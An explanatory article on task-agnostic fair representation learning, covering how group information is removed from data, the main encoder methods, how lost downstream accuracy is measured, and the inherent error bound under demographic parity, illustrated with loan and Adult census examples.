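# How Much Accuracy Task-Agnostic Fair Representations Lose, and How the Loss Is Measured

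## What is a task-agnostic fair representation, and what does it mean for it to lose accuracy?

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that turns a dataset about people into a new version, the fair representation, from which it is hard or impossible to tell whether a person belongs to a particular group, such as a sex, race or age band. The new version keeps as much of the other information as possible so that other people can still train prediction models on it. A representation is task-agnostic if its makers had no labels for the predictions it will later be used for. Models trained on such representations often predict less accurately than models trained on the original records, and the size of the loss depends on the data, the prediction and how one measures it.

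The idea in its present form comes from *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013), which proposed a representation with two competing aims, hiding group membership and keeping everything else about the person. It built on a framework by Cynthia Dwork and others, in which an impartial party would map people to an intermediate representation and several vendors would then build their own classifiers on it. That framework had no procedure for people outside the original dataset, so Zemel and colleagues learned a mapping from data that could also be applied to new people. They argued that other classification tasks could reuse the resulting representation. A decade later, *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) found that the field's basic concepts and objectives had not changed.

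### One set of records, several users

Suppose a credit bureau has records of many people's income, address, past debts and length of credit history. One team wants to use them to predict who will repay a loan, another which accounts are fraudulent, and a third which customers are about to leave. Next year a fourth team will want to predict something nobody has thought of yet. The bureau cleans its records once and gives every team the cleaned version.

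*Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) describes three parties: a data producer who cleans the data, a data user who trains a classifier on the cleaned version, and a data regulator who oversees fair use. In the paper's lending example, these are a credit bureau, a bank and a government authority. All three can also be inside one company. In *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024), the leadership sets the fairness criteria, one team cleans the data, and engineers, marketers and salespeople use it. The producer may never see the labels that the users care about. For example, a bank's list of who defaulted on a certain type of loan is commercially confidential (McNamara, 2019, *Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness*), so the credit bureau has to clean the data without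 it.

The alternative is to give every team the raw records and ask each to make its own model fair. The leadership would then have to audit each model separately, which Pouget and colleagues expect to become prohibitively complex and expensive. With cleaned data, the regulator can examine the representation once.

Another reason is that vendors may have no incentive to be fair. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) distinguish an indifferent vendor, who wants accurate predictions and does not care whether they are fair, from an adversarial vendor, who tries to discriminate. Asking either vendor to add a fairness constraint offers little protection, but neither can use group information if it is really gone from the data.

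McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019) argue in *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning* that this protection also disadvantages honest users, because restrictions meant for adversarial users apply to everyone else too. They call the extra loss, relative to a trusted user who has the original data, the cost of mistrust. McNamara thinks other methods may be preferable where a single user is trustworthy and a regulator can punish violations.

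### Why deleting the column is not enough

Deleting the column for sex or race, an approach known as fairness through unawareness, does not remove that information from the records, because other columns also carry it. In the United States, ZIP codes are closely related to ethnicity, and lenders have used neighbourhood as a stand-in for race, a practice known as redlining. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of names in a résumé, which reveal gender, and browsing history, in which a combination of items can reveal a person's group. The paper measures the problem by training a classifier to predict the group from the remaining columns. The classifier's score is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that the remaining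 columns still contain all the information in the deleted one.

One could also delete the columns that reveal the group. Sharma (2026), who works at the lending company Upstart, reports in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that practitioners typically do this and that predictive performance suffers. In his hypothetical example, length of credit history would be valuable for judging a loan application but could also reveal the applicant's age. Deleting that column removes evidence about creditworthiness along with the hint about age. Deleting columns one by one can also miss sets of columns that reveal the group only in combination. A fair representation is an attempt to do better by transforming all the columns at once.

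### The terms

X is a person's original record, and S is the sensitive attribute, the group membership that decisions should not depend on. The encoder f turns X into the representation Z = f(X), usually a list of numbers. Some encoders also take S as input. The data user never sees X. A downstream task is any prediction later made from the representation. For a given task, the user has labels Y, such as "repaid" or "did not repay", and trains a classifier g that predicts Ŷ = g(Z).

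Sometimes one data user shares its labels with the producer, who uses them to train the encoder. That user's task is called the proxy task, and it is the only task with labels available during training. All other tasks are transfer tasks. If the loan team shares its repayment records, loan repayment is the proxy task, while fraud and customer departures are transfer tasks.

The distinction matters more as reusing representations becomes normal. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts language models such as BERT and GPT-4 among the general representations people now use to build text classifiers, so Z can be either a cleaned table or the internal features of a pre-trained model. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) notes that such representations are often applied to unknown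 tasks and settings, and that a fairness constraint tuned to one task may not carry over to another.

### Three gaps between groups

An invented example is enough to define all the fairness measures. The loan team's classifier, trained on the original records, decides on 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups. The positive label, Y = 1, means the applicant would repay, and the positive prediction, Ŷ = 1, means the classifier approves the loan.

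| | Group S = 0 | Group S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and approved | 54 | 30 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 8 | 6 |
| Approved in total | 62 | 36 |

The **base-rate gap** is the difference between the groups in how often the true label is positive:

|P(Y = 1 | S = 0) − P(Y = 1 | S = 1)| = |0.60 − 0.40| = 0.20

The gap between groups in their rates of positive labels depends on the task and the sensitive attribute, and exists before anyone trains a classifier. In Adult, a widely used set of census records where the task is to predict whether income exceeds $50,000, Ceccon and colleagues report positive labels for 31% of men and 11% of women, a gap of 0.20. With marital status as the sensitive attribute, the gap in the same data is 0.38. In Folktables, another census dataset, the gap in employment between white people and everyone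 else is only 0.06.

The **demographic parity gap** is the difference in how often the classifier predicts the positive label:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)| = |0.62 − 0.36| = 0.26

Here the classifier has made the difference between the groups larger than it was in the labels.

The **equalized odds gap** compares mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of non-repayers whom the classifier approves: 8 of 40 in the first group, 6 of 60 in the second, so 0.20 and 0.10. The false negative rate is the share of repayers whom it turns down: 6 of 60 and 10 of 40, so 0.10 and 0.25. Madras and colleagues add the two differences:

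|P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = 1)| + |P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, S = 0) − P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, S = 1)| = 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25

These measures can disagree. In this example, a classifier that made no mistakes would have an equalized odds gap of zero but a demographic parity gap of 0.20, the same as the base-rate gap. Madras and colleagues therefore consider demographic parity of limited use when base rates differ. A weakness of equalized odds is that it treats the labels as correct, even when they reflect discrimination.

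Demographic parity also has a practical advantage for a task-agnostic encoder: its formula does not contain Y, so a producer can bound the gap for every possible task without knowing any of them. Luo and colleagues define a representation as fair to within a tolerance ε if no downstream classifier, for any task, can have a demographic parity gap above ε. The largest gap comes from the classifier that best tells the groups apart. McNamara and colleagues proved in 2017 that the gap can never exceed 1 − 2B, where B is the lowest balanced error rate (the average of the error rates in the two groups) that any predictor of S from Z can reach. If the best possible predictor still gets 45% of each group wrong, no downstream classifier can have a gap above 0.10. A single audit of the representation can therefore cover every task, although in practice the auditor has to estimate B with a predictor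 that may not be the best one. Equalized odds depends on Y, so a producer without labels cannot check it this way.

### Lost downstream performance

Accuracy is the share of correct predictions. The classifier in the table approves 84 people who would repay and turns down 86 who would not, so it is right 170 times out of 200, an accuracy of 85%. It is an unconstrained baseline: a classifier trained on the original data with no fairness measure. Now the loan team trains the same kind of classifier on the cleaned data, and it reaches, say, 83%. The lost downstream performance on a task t is the difference:

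Loss(t) = accuracy of the unconstrained classifier on X − accuracy of the same kind of classifier on Z

For the loan task, the loss is 2 percentage points. The two models must be of the same kind, because if the team used a large neural network on X and a simple linear model on Z, the difference would mix the effect of the cleaning with the effect of the weaker model. If the baseline's inputs include the column for S, the loss also includes whatever accuracy that column added by itself.

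Each task needs its own baseline. On California census records, Pouget and colleagues' baselines reached 80.0% accuracy when predicting whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, and 72.7% on a task about travel time to work. A classifier on Z that scored 72% on both tasks would lose 8 points on the first and less than 1 point on the second.

In principle, the loss cannot be negative. Transforming data adds no information and may destroy some, as McNamara explains in his thesis, so the best possible classifier on Z = f(X) is never more accurate than the best possible classifier on X. Measured losses are still sometimes zero or negative, because real classifiers are trained on limited data and are not the best possible, and a transformation can make learning easier.

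So far this is the loss on a single task, but the bureau has three teams and expects more. If the losses are 2 points for loans, 5 for fraud and 11 for customer departures, the average is 6 and the worst is 11, but someone who looked only at the loan team would report 2. The fourth team's loss is unknown because its task does not exist yet. A loss over many unknown tasks is therefore always an estimate from the tasks that have labels, and it depends on how well those tasks represent the rest.

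Pouget and colleagues argue that the single-task figure can be badly misleading. Suppose the bureau judges its encoder only by the loan task. It could then replace each person's representation with the loan classifier's yes-or-no prediction. Accuracy and fairness on the loan task would stay the same, so by that measure nothing would be lost. But the fraud team would receive only a column of loan decisions.

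Zemel and colleagues already ran a small test on a task their encoder was not trained for. They took the Adult data, removed age from the inputs, and trained the encoder with gender as the sensitive attribute and income as the proxy task. They then used the representation to predict age and compared the result with a linear predictor on the original inputs. Accuracy dropped by less than 7%, while the demographic parity gap shrank by more than 97%. The second figure is almost certainly a proportion of the original gap, so the first is probably a proportion too, rather than percentage points. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one transfer task in one dataset, and age is related to income, which probably made the transfer easier than it would be for an unrelated prediction.

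## How does an encoder remove group information, and what else does it remove?

An encoder is a function with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network. To train it, the data producer chooses a number that measures how bad the representation is, the loss, and adjusts the parameters step by step until the loss stops falling. Pouget and colleagues give a general form that covers most methods for learning fair representations:

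L = λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r + λ_y L_y

The fairness loss L_f is large when Z reveals the group S. The reconstruction loss L_r is large when another model, the decoder, fails to recover the original record X from Z. The proxy-task loss L_y is large when a classifier on Z predicts the proxy labels badly. The producer sets the weights on these three losses before training. Only their proportions matter, because doubling all three weights leaves the best encoder unchanged.

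### What each weight does

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric* that an encoder trained on the fairness loss alone could give every person the same Z. This would remove all information about the group, but also everything useful for prediction, so the credit bureau needs at least one of the other losses.

If training adds only the proxy-task loss to the fairness loss, with loan repayment as the proxy task, the encoder keeps whatever helps to predict repayment. A detail useful only to the fraud team does not lower the proxy-task loss. If that detail also weakly predicts the applicant's group, keeping it raises the fairness loss, so training removes it. Madras and colleagues warn that without reconstruction, training against an adversary will "stamp out any information not relevant to the label". They used no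 reconstruction loss for a single task. For transfer tasks they added it, and got better results without the proxy-task classifier. According to Pouget and colleagues, many prominent methods nevertheless set the reconstruction weight λ_r to zero.

A reconstruction loss protects information in general, but it doesn't weight that information by how useful it will be. It typically adds up the squared errors in every column. If one applicant in a hundred has been bankrupt, a decoder that always outputs "never bankrupt" is right 99 times out of 100, so keeping this fact in Z barely lowers the loss, even though a lender would badly want it. Z also has limited room, and the room used for rebuilding the record is not available for the proxy task. Pouget and colleagues saw both effects when they replaced the proxy-task part of one method with a reconstruction loss. Results improved on tasks barely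 related to the proxy task and got worse on tasks closely related to it.

Many methods give the decoder both Z and S, so Z doesn't need to contain group information for the decoder to rebuild the record. This reduces the conflict between reconstruction and fairness.

### Blurring a feature that differs between groups

Raising λ_f makes the groups harder to tell apart, which the encoder can only achieve by changing features that differ between them. Suppose older applicants have an average credit history of 20 years and younger applicants 8. A simple encoder could subtract the group average from each person's figure, so a younger applicant with 12 years and an older one with 24 would both get +4. If histories are spread around the average in the same way in both groups, this number gives no information about which group a person belongs to.

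The encoder keeps the order within each group but removes the 12-year difference between these two people. If a long history predicts repayment equally well at any age, the older applicant is the safer borrower, but the bank sees +4 for both and has to treat them alike.

Real records are harder because the encoder must also align combinations of columns. Income and credit history might each have the same distribution in both groups, while a high income with a short history is still more common among the young. The encoder then has to change the relationship between the two columns, and a lender may need that relationship.

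The methods below differ mainly in how they compute L_f, and this affects how much they blur and how much else they lose.

### Training against an adversary

LAFTR (Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations), the 2018 method of Madras and colleagues, trains the encoder against an adversary h, a network that guesses S from Z. The adversary's score is

A(h) = P(h = 0 | S = 0) + P(h = 1 | S = 1) − 1

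that is, the share of each group that it identifies correctly, added together, minus one. Guessing at random scores 0 and perfect identification scores 1. Training alternates between two steps. With the adversary fixed, the encoder, decoder and proxy-task classifier take a small step that lowers the total loss, which includes the adversary's score. Then, with those three fixed, the adversary takes a small step that raises its score.

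Scoring each group separately matters when one group is much larger. If 90% of applicants belong to one group, an adversary that always predicts that group is right 90% of the time, but its score here is 0. Madras and colleagues show that the cross-entropy loss used in earlier adversarial work can misdirect the adversary on unbalanced data like this.

The best possible adversary's score equals 1 − 2B, McNamara and colleagues' limit on demographic parity gaps, written in terms of correct guesses instead of errors. The proof that it is a limit takes only a few lines. Let g be any yes-or-no classifier on Z, and suppose it approves group 0 more often. Its gap is

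P(g = 1 | S = 0) − P(g = 1 | S = 1)

We can turn g into an adversary that guesses group 0 when g approves and group 1 when g rejects. This adversary correctly identifies a share P(g = 1 | S = 0) of group 0 and a share 1 − P(g = 1 | S = 1) of group 1. Adding these shares and subtracting one gives the gap of g. The best adversary h* scores at least as well as this one, so A(h*) ≥ gap(g). If g approves group 1 more often, the same argument works with the guesses swapped.

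The loan team's original classifier, for instance, approved 62% of the first group and 36% of the second, a gap of 0.26. An adversary can use the same classifier to guess "first group" for each approval and "second group" for each rejection. It is then right for 62% of the first group and 64% of the second, and 0.62 + 0.64 − 1 is also 0.26.

A similar proof works for equalized odds, but the adversary must also receive the true label Y, and its score is the sum of its success among people with Y = 0 and its success among people with Y = 1. The limit therefore holds only for the task whose labels the producer had. For example, hiding age from an adversary that receives loan repayment labels doesn't limit the equalized odds gap of a fraud classifier.

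LAFTR trains its encoder to obscure any information its adversary can use to predict S. In principle, the encoder can preserve a feature unrelated to S if keeping it lowers the reconstruction or proxy-task loss.

### Why a weak adversary makes data look fair

The limit holds for the best possible adversary, which nobody has. The adversary used in training is a network of fixed size, trained for a fixed number of steps. Its score can be low because Z contains no group information or because the adversary fails to detect it. If it scores 0.05 and a better model would score 0.30, the producer may promise a bank a gap of at most 0.05, and the bank's classifier may then have a gap of 0.30.

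Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, used the Adult census data to test two adversarial methods, MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting, whose developers had reported almost complete removal of S. A classifier of the same design as the training adversary could not predict gender at all from the raw representations. The same kind of classifier could predict gender after Gupta and colleagues rescaled each number in Z to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a routine step before training a classifier. Building a similar rescaling step into the adversary during training made little difference.

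The fairness of predictions also depends on the downstream model. In the same study, a couple of LAFTR representations gave small demographic parity gaps with fairly simple classifiers (logistic regression or a support vector machine), but more complex models such as random forests made unfair predictions from them.

Cerrato and colleagues ran a much larger audit. They trained eight kinds of encoder on six datasets at a range of fairness weights, then tried to predict S from the results using automated machine learning, software that searches through many models and configurations. Encoders that add randomness or round Z to a small set of values lost the group information at high fairness weights. The deterministic, unrounded encoders, one of them adversarial, mostly kept it, and the software predicted S from their output well above chance at many or all settings. Some of these encoders had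 produced fair-looking decisions on their own proxy task.

Cerrato and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. If every layer of a network turns different inputs into different outputs, each Z corresponds to exactly one X, so Z contains as much information about S as X did. Training can make that information hard to find but cannot remove it. This theorem is weaker evidence than the audit because it doesn't apply when a network merges different records. The common ReLU activation can merge records by turning every negative number into zero, and so can rounding. Even when the theorem applies, the information may be encoded in too complex a way for any realistic classifier to use.

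A weak adversary also makes the measured loss of accuracy too small. When group information stays in Z, the useful information associated with it stays too, so accuracy remains high. The fairness score still looks good, so the method appears to have removed S with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Measuring the distance between the groups

Another way to compute L_f is to measure directly how far apart the two groups' distributions of Z are. Maximum mean discrepancy does this by comparing pairs of people. A function k(z, z′) gives a similarity close to 1 for two nearby representations and close to 0 for two distant ones, and

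MMD² = average k within group 0 + average k within group 1 − 2 × average k between the groups

The Variational Fair Autoencoder, which Christos Louizos and colleagues published in 2016, penalizes the discrepancy between the groups' representations. The discrepancy is zero if people resemble members of the other group as much as members of their own. This penalty needs no adversary network, but a small value is weak evidence that the group information is gone. In one comparison by Madras and colleagues on health insurance records, adding a reconstruction loss cut the discrepancy to about a thirtieth, yet a separate network still predicted the patient's age group with 79% accuracy, the same as before. Always guessing the larger group would have been 74% accurate.

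Maximum mean discrepancy belongs to a family of distances called integral probability metrics. Each one starts from a set V of functions that assign a number to every z, and finds the function whose average differs most between the groups:

d_V = largest value, over all v in V, of |average of v(Z) in group 0 − average of v(Z) in group 1|

If V contains every possible yes-or-no function, d_V is the score of the best adversary, but that set is far too large to search. Kim and colleagues argue that a large V also makes the result less reliable, because it requires estimating too many parameters from the training data. Their method, sIPM-LFR, uses a very small V made up of single artificial neurons, which are functions of the form σ(θ·z + μ), where σ is the S-shaped sigmoid curve.

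They proved that, weak as this adversary looks, the two distributions are identical if the distance is exactly zero. A steep sigmoid is nearly a straight cut through the data, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other, and two distributions must be identical if they put the same share of people on each side of every possible cut.

In practice the distance is small but never zero. Kim and colleagues proved that a small distance still limits how much classifiers' scores differ between groups, for large classes of classifiers that include those a shallow neural network can approximate well. This guarantee is weaker than LAFTR's because it doesn't cover every classifier, but the distance is easier to compute. sIPM-LFR can use either the proxy-task loss or the reconstruction loss, and what it discards besides group differences depends on that choice.

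### Limiting mutual information

The mutual information I(Z; S) is the average amount by which seeing Z reduces uncertainty about S. It is zero only if Z and S are independent. Gupta and colleagues proved that an upper limit on I(Z; S) also limits the demographic parity gap of every classifier on Z, but guaranteeing a small gap requires a very low limit. With two groups of equal size, their formula guarantees a gap below 0.20 only if I(Z; S) is below about 0.005 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information). If Z fully revealed a person's group, I(Z; S) would be 0.69 nats.

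They also use mutual information to explain why adversarial training can fail. An adversary's success shows that the representation Z contains at least a certain amount of information about the group S. Training the encoder against the adversary lowers this minimum, but the true amount can stay high. A safe method has to lower an upper bound on the information instead.

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, found such a limit. If the encoder uses only X and some random noise, then

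I(Z; S) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | S)

The information Z carries about the group S equals I(Z; X), its information about the record X, minus I(Z; X | S), the information it adds about the record for someone who already knows the group. The method that later papers call CVIB lowers I(Z; X) by compressing Z, and keeps I(Z; X | S) high by training a decoder to rebuild X from Z and S together. Because the decoder already has S, any part of Z that only repeats S raises I(Z; X) without improving the reconstruction, so training removes it.

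Compression also removes information unrelated to S. The compression term comes from *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016), where it is meant to make Z ignore as many details of X as possible. It penalizes keeping any detail, even one unrelated to S, so a detail survives only if it improves the reconstruction or the proxy task enough to offset the penalty. How much is lost depends on how the method limits the information. MIFR, a 2019 method by Jiaming Song and colleagues, uses I(Z; X) as the upper bound on I(Z; S), so it treats all information about a person as if it might reveal the group. Gupta and colleagues blame this bound for MIFR's failure to reach high accuracy on Adult even when they allowed larger gaps.

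The first of two changes that FCRL makes is to the proxy task. If repayment (Y) differs between groups, some of what predicts repayment also reveals the group (S), so rewarding the encoder for everything that predicts Y works against removing S. FCRL instead rewards I(Y; Z | S), the information about repayment that Z adds once the group is known. On Adult, this reduced the gap sharply with only a slight drop in accuracy, while the ordinary reward lost more accuracy for the same reduction.

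The other change replaces the decoder with a matching task. A network receives a record and several representations from the same group, and must pick the one that belongs to the record. S doesn't help it choose, because all the candidates share the same S. Z can also leave out details that aren't needed to tell people apart. Gupta and colleagues found that reconstruction gave high accuracy but large gaps, and that matching could produce smaller gaps.

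Conditioning on S has a risk, which the FCRL paper acknowledges. If a long credit history predicted repayment in one group and default in the other, equally strongly, it would be very informative to someone who knows the group, so FCRL would reward the encoder for keeping it. But the bank doesn't know the group, so the history would not help it predict repayment.

### A decision tree as the encoder

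Another way to limit Z is to allow it only a fixed number of values. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) does this with a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions such as "older than 24?" until each person reaches an endpoint, called a leaf. Everyone in a leaf receives the same Z, made of the median of each numerical column and the most common value of each categorical column among the training records in that leaf.

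The tree chooses its questions to minimise

FairGini = (1 − γ) Gini_y + γ (0.5 − Gini_s)

where Gini = 2p(1 − p), and p is the share of people in the leaf with a positive proxy label (for Gini_y) or in one of the two groups (for Gini_s). Gini is 0 when everyone in the leaf is alike and 0.5 when the leaf is evenly mixed. The formula therefore favours leaves whose members agree on the label and are mixed by group. Take γ = 0.5 and a leaf in which 90% repay, so Gini_y is 0.18. If the two groups are equally common there, FairGini is 0.09. If one group makes up 90% of the leaf, it is 0.25, and the tree will look for a different question.

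Z has so few possible values that the best adversary can be found by counting. For each leaf, it predicts the group whose members are more likely to land there. Suppose three leaves hold 50%, 30% and 20% of group 0 and 40%, 30% and 30% of group 1. Adding the larger share in each leaf and subtracting one gives 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.10, so no classifier on Z can have a gap above 0.10. In practice, the shares are estimated from a sample, so FARE adds a margin for sampling error to produce its certificates of fairness.

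The encoder also removes every difference between people in the same leaf, including differences unrelated to S. In one example with six leaves, everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science received the same representation. A user predicting something else about these people, such as their travel time to work, could not distinguish a manager in her thirties from a chief executive of 60. Even at its most accurate settings, FARE was up to 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the unconstrained baseline on the proxy task.

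More leaves would keep more detail, but each leaf would hold fewer people, making the counts less certain. Pouget and colleagues built a version that splits leaves to reduce reconstruction error and tried up to 12,800 leaves. With more than about 200 leaves, the certificate was generally unavailable.

### One reversible encoder per group

Normalizing flows are neural networks that you can run backwards to recover the input exactly. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021), by Mislav Balunović, Anian Ruoss and Martin Vechev, trains one for each group, f₀ and f₁, so that their outputs have nearly the same distribution. Subtracting 20 years from older applicants' credit histories and 8 years from younger applicants' is a very simple version of this.

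Because each encoder is reversible, one can calculate how common any value z is in a group from how common the corresponding original record is:

p(z | S = s) = p(x | S = s) × |det J|, with x = f_s⁻¹(z)

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the inverse function, and its determinant corrects for how much the encoder stretches or squeezes the data around that point. Given both densities, the best adversary predicts the group in which z is more common. The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of how common the original records are, and Jovanović and colleagues object that reliable estimates of this kind require restrictive assumptions about the data. The producer must also know S for each new person to choose the encoder.

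Someone who knows a person's group can undo the encoding and recover the whole record. A user who doesn't know the group can't tell which of two possible records, one from each group, produced a given z, and this is the information the encoding loses. Cerrato and colleagues' theorem does not rule this method out, because the theorem concerns a single one-to-one map from X to Z, and here people with different records can share the same Z.

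The harm from this ambiguity depends on which people the two encoders give the same representation. Suppose the encoder for younger applicants also reversed the sign, so that a history four years longer than average became −4. If histories are symmetrical around the average, the groups would still look identical and the fairness loss would be just as low. But +4 would now mean an unusually long history for an older applicant and an unusually short one for a younger applicant, so the bank could learn little from it. A reconstruction loss would not penalize the reversal if its decoder received S, because the decoder could undo it. A proxy-task loss would penalize it, but only for features that matter to the proxy task.

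### Which methods researchers still compare

These techniques date from 2022 or earlier, but researchers still used several of them as baselines in 2024. Pouget and colleagues tested FARE, sIPM-LFR, CVIB, FCRL and fair normalizing flows that year. Cerrato and colleagues tested eight methods, including Zemel and colleagues' original from 2013, the Variational Fair Autoencoder and a generic adversarial encoder. Jovanović and colleagues left LAFTR out of their main plots because other researchers had found its training unstable. These comparisons do not establish which methods researchers still used in 2025 and 2026.

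## How much error must any fair representation accept on a single task?

The fairness requirement itself causes some error, whichever encoder the producer chooses. In the loan example, where 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay, a perfect classifier has a demographic parity gap of 0.20 and could close it only by making mistakes. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a classifier approves both groups at the same rate, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the base-rate gap.

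### The proof

Let b₀ and b₁ be the shares of groups 0 and 1 with a positive label, r₀ and r₁ the shares the classifier predicts to be positive, and e₀ and e₁ the shares it gets wrong.

Take one group alone. If 60 of its 100 members would repay and the classifier approves 50, it must have turned down at least 10 people who would repay. It may have made more mistakes than that, because a wrongful approval and a wrongful rejection cancel out in the total, but it can't have made fewer. So in each group

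|b₀ − r₀| ≤ e₀ and |b₁ − r₁| ≤ e₁

The triangle inequality says that the direct distance between two numbers is never longer than a route through other numbers. Going from b₀ to b₁ by way of r₀ and r₁ gives

|b₀ − b₁| ≤ |b₀ − r₀| + |r₀ − r₁| + |r₁ − b₁| ≤ e₀ + |r₀ − r₁| + e₁

Under exact demographic parity r₀ equals r₁, the middle term disappears, and

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁|

In the loan example, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.20. The bank could approve half of each group and make at least 10 mistakes in each, or approve 60% of each and make at least 20 in the second group. Either way, at least one group's error rate is at least half the base-rate gap. In the journal version of the paper, Zhao and Gordon (2022) compare the bound to an uncertainty principle. They also extend it to more than two groups, where it no longer has a simple formula but can be computed by solving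 a linear program.

The proof uses no property of the encoder or the classifier, so it applies to every method in the previous section and to classifiers trained on the original records.

If the classifier's demographic parity gap is d instead of zero, the middle term is d, and the same inequality gives

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁| − d

For a representation, d can be the score of the best possible adversary, since no classifier on Z has a larger gap. If that score is 0.05, every loan classifier trained on Z has error rates on the two groups that sum to at least 0.15. A regulator could also use the inequality to check a producer's claim. Suppose the producer reports an adversary score of 0.05, but the bank's classifier on Z misclassifies only 4% of one group and 5% of the other. The classifier's demographic parity gap must then be at least 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.11, so the producer's adversary was too weak.

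### The Adult income data

In the copy of the Adult census data that McNamara and colleagues used, men made up 67.1% of the sample, and 30.8% of men and 11.1% of women earned more than $50,000. Because these base rates differ by 0.197, the error rates for men and women must sum to at least 0.197 under exact parity.

The effect on overall error depends on who bears the mistakes:

overall error = 0.671 × error among men + 0.329 × error among women

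Overall error is lowest, at 0.329 × 0.197 or about 6.5%, if all the mistakes fall on women, the smaller group. Such a classifier would be right about every man. It would predict a high income for 30.8% of women, and this prediction would be wrong for 19.7% of all women. If all the mistakes fell on men, the minimum overall error would be 13.2%.

Zhao and Gordon point out that the bound treats the two groups equally whatever their size, so overall error can be low even when the error rate for a minority is high. For example, if a minority were 5% of the population and the base-rate gap were 0.40, a classifier could satisfy parity with an overall error of 2% while misclassifying 40% of the minority.

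### A limit on total error, not on the extra error

The 6.5% is a minimum for all of a classifier's errors on Adult, including the many it would make without any fairness measure. It therefore does not estimate how much accuracy a fair representation loses. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network to predict income, then retrained it against an adversary that guessed gender from the network's last hidden layer. In their copy of the data, the base rates were 0.310 and 0.113, which gives the same gap of 0.197. Subtracting each demographic parity gap from 0.197 gives the bound in the last column below.

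| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Demographic parity gap | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

Without the adversary, the network got about 19.5% of men and 8% of women wrong. Those rates sum to 0.275, well above the 0.197 that exact parity requires, so the theorem does not imply that parity would reduce accuracy here. With an adversary weight of 5, the demographic parity gap fell from 0.189 to 0.032 and overall error rose by 0.9 percentage points. At a weight of 50, the gap was hardly smaller, but error rose by another 3.5 points. The lower bound barely changed between those two settings, so most of the additional error probably came from the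 training rather than the fairness requirement. Zhao and Gordon report one figure per setting, without a range, so the smallest differences may be noise.

The loss can be zero even when base rates differ. Suppose half of each group has a stable job. In the first group, 90% of people with a stable job and 30% of those without one would repay; in the second, 70% and 10% would. The base rates are 60% and 40%, as before. The best classifier approves everyone with a stable job and nobody else, even if each person's group is one of its inputs. It misclassifies 20% of each group and approves half of each. An encoder that passed on only job status would therefore hide the group completely and lose no accuracy.

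The bound can also make the loss look smaller than it is. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives an example with two groups of equal size. In the advantaged group, everyone has the same record, and 75% have a positive label. In the disadvantaged group, half the people have that record, and half of those have a positive label. The rest have a worse record and never have a positive label. The base rates are 0.75 and 0.25, so the bound on the sum of error rates is 0.50, or 25% overall error. Under exact parity, the lowest possible error is 37.5%, which the classifier reaches by approving a randomly chosen half of the advantaged group and everyone in the disadvantaged group who has the better record. The best unconstrained classifier has an error of 25%, so parity adds 12.5 percentage points of error, whereas comparing that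 classifier with the bound would suggest that parity adds none.

### The true minimum when labels are hard to predict

The accuracy lost by enforcing parity depends on how predictable each person's label is. Let c be the chance that a person's label is positive, given everything on record, including the group. A positive prediction is wrong with probability 1 − c and a negative one with probability c, so the best unconstrained classifier predicts "positive" when c is at least 0.5. Reversing that decision raises the chance of a mistake by |2c − 1|. The increase is 0.04 for an applicant with a 52% chance of repaying and 0.90 for one with a 95% chance. Changing the decisions about borderline people therefore equalizes approval rates with the least loss of accuracy, and the loss can be small if a dataset has many such people.

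Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, work out the most accurate classifier for a given limit on unfairness. For demographic parity it uses a different threshold on c in each group:

threshold for the group approved more often = 0.5 + λ / (2 × that group's share of the population)

threshold for the group approved less often = 0.5 − λ / (2 × that group's share of the population)

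At λ = 0 the classifier is unconstrained, and raising λ narrows the gap between the groups' approval rates. The threshold moves further for a smaller group because changing its approval rate by one percentage point affects fewer people. With the proportions of men and women in the Adult dataset, λ = 0.1 would put the thresholds at 0.57 for men and 0.35 for women.

Running the encoder and then a classifier trained on its fair representation amounts to running a single classifier on the original data, so the combination can't make fewer errors than this optimum at the same level of unfairness. This limit is much more informative than the base-rate gap, but computing it requires the value of c for everyone, and ordinary datasets record only whether the label was positive.

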